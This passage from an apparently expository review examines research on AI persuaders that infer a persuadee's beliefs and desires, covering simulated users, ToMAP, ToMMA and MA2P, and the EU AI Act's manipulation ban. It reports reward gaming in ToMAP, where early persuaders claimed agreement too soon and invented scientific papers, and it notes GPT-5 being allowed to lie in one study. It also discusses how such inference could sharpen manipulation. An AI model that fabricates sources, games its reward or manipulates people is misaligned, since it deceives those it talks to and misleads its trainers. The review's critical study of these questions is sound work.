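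Only the last test compares the simulators' belief changes with those of particular people. The 84 people who discussed social media had also rated the related beliefs before and after the conversation. Moore and colleagues gave each simulator the same starting beliefs as one of these people and ran the conversation three times. They averaged the errors in the final belief in the proposition, the final related beliefs and the changes in those related beliefs.

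The network's error was about a quarter of a point out of 100 smaller than the plainly prompted model's, a result Moore and colleagues call a pilot signal. The figure for people is the error from using the outcomes of others with similar starting beliefs. Moore and colleagues do not compare the simulators with a program that always predicts no change, which would be a demanding baseline for this group. So far, the network avoids some obvious faults but is hardly better than a plain prompt at reproducing what happened to real persuadees.

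### Learning states from conversations

Researchers can also train a model on recorded conversations instead of writing rules for how beliefs change. Ma, Guo and colleagues did this in *Cognitive World Model for Progressive BDI/E Trajectory Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2026), using 150,454 turns from everyday chat, emotional support, recommendations and the donation dialogues. At each turn, their model predicts the person's belief, desire, intention and emotion together with what the person will say.

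The labelling procedure first summarises a person's states over the whole conversation and then assigns them to individual turns. A label for an early turn can therefore reflect something the person said later, which a persuader couldn't have known at the time. Human checks of the belief, desire and intention labels gave a recall of 0.79 and a precision of 0.77.

The model matched 77.6 percent of the emotion labels, compared with 36.4 percent for GPT-5.5. Its predicted beliefs had a similarity of 0.773 to the labels, compared with 0.474 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was not trained on these labels, which may explain part of the gap.

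The model did slightly worse on emotion, at 74.5 percent, when Ma and colleagues let it read the person's actual reply. This is odd, because a reply should make emotion easier to infer. The model may have relied more on other clues, such as the profile it received of each person. Ma and colleagues inferred these profiles from the dialogues, so the profiles may also contain hints about how a conversation went.

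Intention, which matters most for predicting a donation, was the hardest state to predict. The model's similarity score for intention was 0.458, barely above GPT-5.5's 0.442. Ma and colleagues scored only turns that had an intention label, and 91.4 percent of turns had none, so the score doesn't show whether the model can tell when a person has formed an intention.

Ma and colleagues then used the model as a simulated user in 3,600 conversations with six other language models. Llama 4 Scout did best on a measure of how the simulated users' states developed, but Qwen3.7-Plus achieved the conversation's goal more often, according to a language model judge. They built the simulated user from an earlier Qwen model, which may have made it more responsive to Qwen3.7-Plus. They say researchers still need to check whether the inferred states match what people experience.

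### What simulated people get wrong

Some of the clearest comparisons between simulated and real people come from customer service, where the goal is to complete a task rather than change someone's mind. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o handle retail requests, such as returning an order. When they changed only the model that played the customer, GPT-4o's success rate varied from 67.0 to 75.9 percent.

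They also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customers in 18 of the tasks. In the hardest tasks, where GPT-4o had failed in all five trial runs with simulated customers, it succeeded with American customers 30.8 percent of the time. In tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five runs, it succeeded with Americans only 39.0 percent of the time. Regression to the mean may explain part of the first difference, because the researchers chose those tasks because GPT-4o had failed them every time, but it doesn't easily explain the second.

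The gap between simulated and real success rates also varied by dialect, averaging 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. If the same were true of simulated persuadees, a persuader's results in simulation would predict its real effect less accurately for some groups than for others.

Simulated customers used words such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2 percent of their turns, compared with 19.9 percent for real customers. An observer who learned from overly polite simulations how often an unconvinced person says "I'll think about it" would use the wrong likelihoods when talking to Tom. Seshadri and colleagues could reduce some of the gaps by telling the simulated customers to be less polite, but they knew to try this only because they had tested real people.

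*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 customer service tasks. The simulated customers gave more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong. A simulated persuadee with the same habits would be easier to understand and persuade than a real one.

### What an inferred state adds to a persuader

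In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2025) tested whether a persuader is less successful without knowledge of the persuadee's state. Their persuader was a small language model that tried to persuade other language models. It listed three counterclaims that the persuadee might accept, and a separate predictor estimated from the conversation how far the persuadee agreed with each. They trained the persuader by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for raising the persuadee's reported agreement with the main claim.

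The persuadee's report needed some care, because a language model may agree with a claim and also with its opposite. Han and colleagues asked about both on a scale from 0 to 4 and calculated

agreement = 0.5 + (rating of the claim − rating of its opposite) / 8

A persuadee that fully accepts both gets 0.5, the same score as one that is neutral about both.

The predictor chose the correct level of agreement out of five 59.57 percent of the time, compared with 39.69 percent for GPT-4o and 20 percent for guessing. Its training examples came from conversations with the main persuadee, Qwen2.5-7B. The next table shows how many points out of 100 this persuadee moved toward the claim, depending on what information the persuader received, with a column for each of three collections of topics.

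| Information about the persuadee | Change My View | Anthropic | args.me |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted attitudes | 23.01 | 15.82 | 18.75 |
| Attitudes the persuadee reported | 23.57 | 17.05 | 16.65 |
| Random attitudes | 21.63 | 14.66 | 17.17 |
| Full agreement with every counterclaim | 21.69 | 16.14 | 16.55 |
| Counterclaims only, trained without attitudes | 15.57 | 9.55 | 10.45 |

Han and colleagues conclude that the attitude predictor is crucial, but their results only weakly support this. Replacing its estimates with random ones lowered the persuader's performance by 1.2 to 1.6 points, while training the persuader without attitudes lowered it by 6.3 to 8.3 points. Averaged over the three collections, the persuader with random attitudes kept about four-fifths of the full persuader's advantage over the one trained without attitudes. Most of that advantage must therefore have come from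 what the persuader learned in training, since random attitudes gave it no correct information about what the persuadee thought of the counterclaims. On average, the persuader did no better with the persuadee's own reported attitudes than with predicted ones.

This is consistent with the MindGames experiments, in which o3 persuaded people while asking them almost nothing. The result also depends on the persuadee. When Han and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B as the persuadee instead, a persuader trained with neither counterclaims nor attitudes did better than the full system on all three collections. On the Change My View topics, it moved the persuadee by 15.15 points, compared with the full system's 8.82.

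Early versions of the persuader raised their reward in ways that had little to do with good arguments, such as claiming agreement too soon and inventing scientific papers. Han and colleagues reduced this behaviour by adjusting the instructions and rewards, but don't regard those changes as a fundamental solution. These tests used no human persuadees, so they don't show how well such tactics would work on people.

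#### Keeping each side's information private

When one model writes both sides of a conversation, what it knows about one speaker can affect what the other says. Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Persuasion Should be Double-Blind*, found dialogues in which the persuadee effectively tells the persuader which argument to use next. In their own system, ToMMA, separate agents play the two roles. The persuader can't see the persuadee's mental state, and the persuadee can't see the persuader's strategy.

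ToMMA's persuader infers both a belief and a desire, because people need both to act. In Zhang and Zhou's example, someone will go to the post office only if they believe it is open and have a letter to send, so a persuader can stop them either by telling them it is closed or by removing their need to send the letter. Likewise, Tom will take the shift only if he thinks he can fit it in and wants to help.

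Even with the double-blind rule, the inference is fairly easy, because the simulated persuadee reveals its belief in one round and its desire in the next, and hides nothing on purpose. A third agent, the observer, also checks the persuader's inferences. In one example, the persuadee hoped for relaxation "within my budget", and the persuader kept discussing money until the observer redirected it to relaxation. If the observer knows the persuadee's true state, its corrections reveal some of the information the rule is meant to protect.

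Zhang and Zhou did not test ToMMA without the inferences, so their experiments don't measure how much the inferences contribute. When they asked their judge, GPT-3.5, to take the persuadee's place and say whether it felt persuaded, its answer was yes for 88.87 percent of the human donation dialogues and 90.75 percent of the machine-written DailyPersuasion dialogues. When it first had to infer the persuadee's belief and desire and check whether the persuader had addressed them, the figures fell to 79.87 and 54.80 percent.

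Zhang and Zhou interpret the larger fall for DailyPersuasion as a sign that those dialogues don't follow human reasoning. But only 54 percent of the persuadees in the full donation corpus gave anything. Although donating isn't the same as being persuaded, a judge that labels 80 or 89 percent of these persuadees as convinced probably overestimates how many were.

#### Inferring one state at a time

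Ma and colleagues' stepwise procedure, Think Thrice Before You Speak, ends by choosing a strategy for the persuader. In practice, it starts from a short summary of the dialogue instead of an explicit guess about intention, which keeps a wrong guess from distorting the inferred desire and belief. It then uses the summary to find similar turns among 1,564 labelled examples.

The system infers desire by averaging the language model's probabilities with the proportions of the labels in the five most similar examples. Suppose the model gives Tom a 0.2 probability of being unwilling, 0.5 of being hesitant and 0.3 of being willing. If four of the five examples are labelled unwilling and one hesitant, the averages are 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15, so the system would label him unwilling.

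| Percentage correct | Desire | Belief | Next strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 50.43 | 38.64 | 21.42 |
| Qwen3-8B with the system | 72.82 | 54.64 | 39.78 |
| The system without dialogue summaries | 64.67 | 53.07 | 34.71 |
| GPT-5 alone | 71.62 | 21.84 | 22.81 |

These scores measure agreement with labels for fictional persuadees. A language model proposed the labels and human annotators corrected them. GPT-5 graded the inferred beliefs. The examples came from the same set of dialogues as the test, which gave the system an advantage in matching the labels. GPT-5 did not have these examples, which may also explain its low score on belief, since an answer that identified only whether the belief was favourable got half marks.

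The strategy labeled correct was the one the persuader in the dialogue used next, whether or not another would have worked better. Removing the summaries therefore shows how much they help match the labels, but not how much worse a persuader would do if it knew less about the persuadee.

*MA2P* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work further, using separate agents to interpret the conversation, infer beliefs and desires, carry out a strategy, maintain a memory and evaluate performance. Another component chooses a general strategy at the start. Zhang and colleagues report a higher rate of successful persuasion than other systems, but that comparison alone can't separate the benefit of inferring mental states from the benefit of the other components.

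### Auditing influence and sharpening manipulation

An estimate of what someone believes can help protect or exploit them. An auditor could track a persuadee's estimated beliefs through a conversation and examine any turn where the beliefs changed without a good argument. Moore and colleagues suggest using comparisons with human belief trajectories to constrain or audit persuasive systems, instead of training those systems to be as persuasive as possible. A manipulative system could use the same estimates to learn which kinds of pressure work on a particular person.

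Inference that is too unreliable for an audit could still be useful for manipulation. Someone who sends messages to a million people can benefit from estimates that are only slightly better than chance, because small gains add up. An auditor who claims that a system misled a particular person has to be right about that person. However, the results from *ToMAP* suggest that the gain from using such inference to persuade may be small.

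Moore and colleagues recommend limits on the strategies a persuader may use, human oversight, and tests that look for deception and exploitation. Their own experiments show why such limits matter, because GPT-5's instructions permitted it to lie if lying made its side more persuasive. An ethics board had approved the study, and participants had consented and could stop at any time, but people who meet a persuasive system outside an experiment may have none of these protections.

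Han and colleagues say that people should know when an AI is trying to persuade them and be able to opt out. They also promise expert review, a controlled release of their models, and guidelines against malicious use. Zhang and Zhou restricted their dataset to topics they considered safe, left out user profiles, and plan to review the data before release and monitor how others use it. Most of these measures depend on the cooperation of whoever obtains the system, and someone who intends to manipulate people can ignore the guidelines and has no reason to offer a way to opt out.

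Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited placing on the market, putting into service or using AI systems that employ subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

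A second rule in the same article prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It too applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Neither rule prohibits persuasion or inferring what someone thinks in itself. If an AI system falsely told Tom that the food bank would close without him, that would be deceptive and might change his decision, but losing a few Saturday mornings would hardly count as significant harm. The same lie could fall under the first rule if it led him to give away his savings.

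To apply that rule, a regulator must judge what the person would have decided without the technique, which neither a randomised trial nor the person's memory can reliably show.
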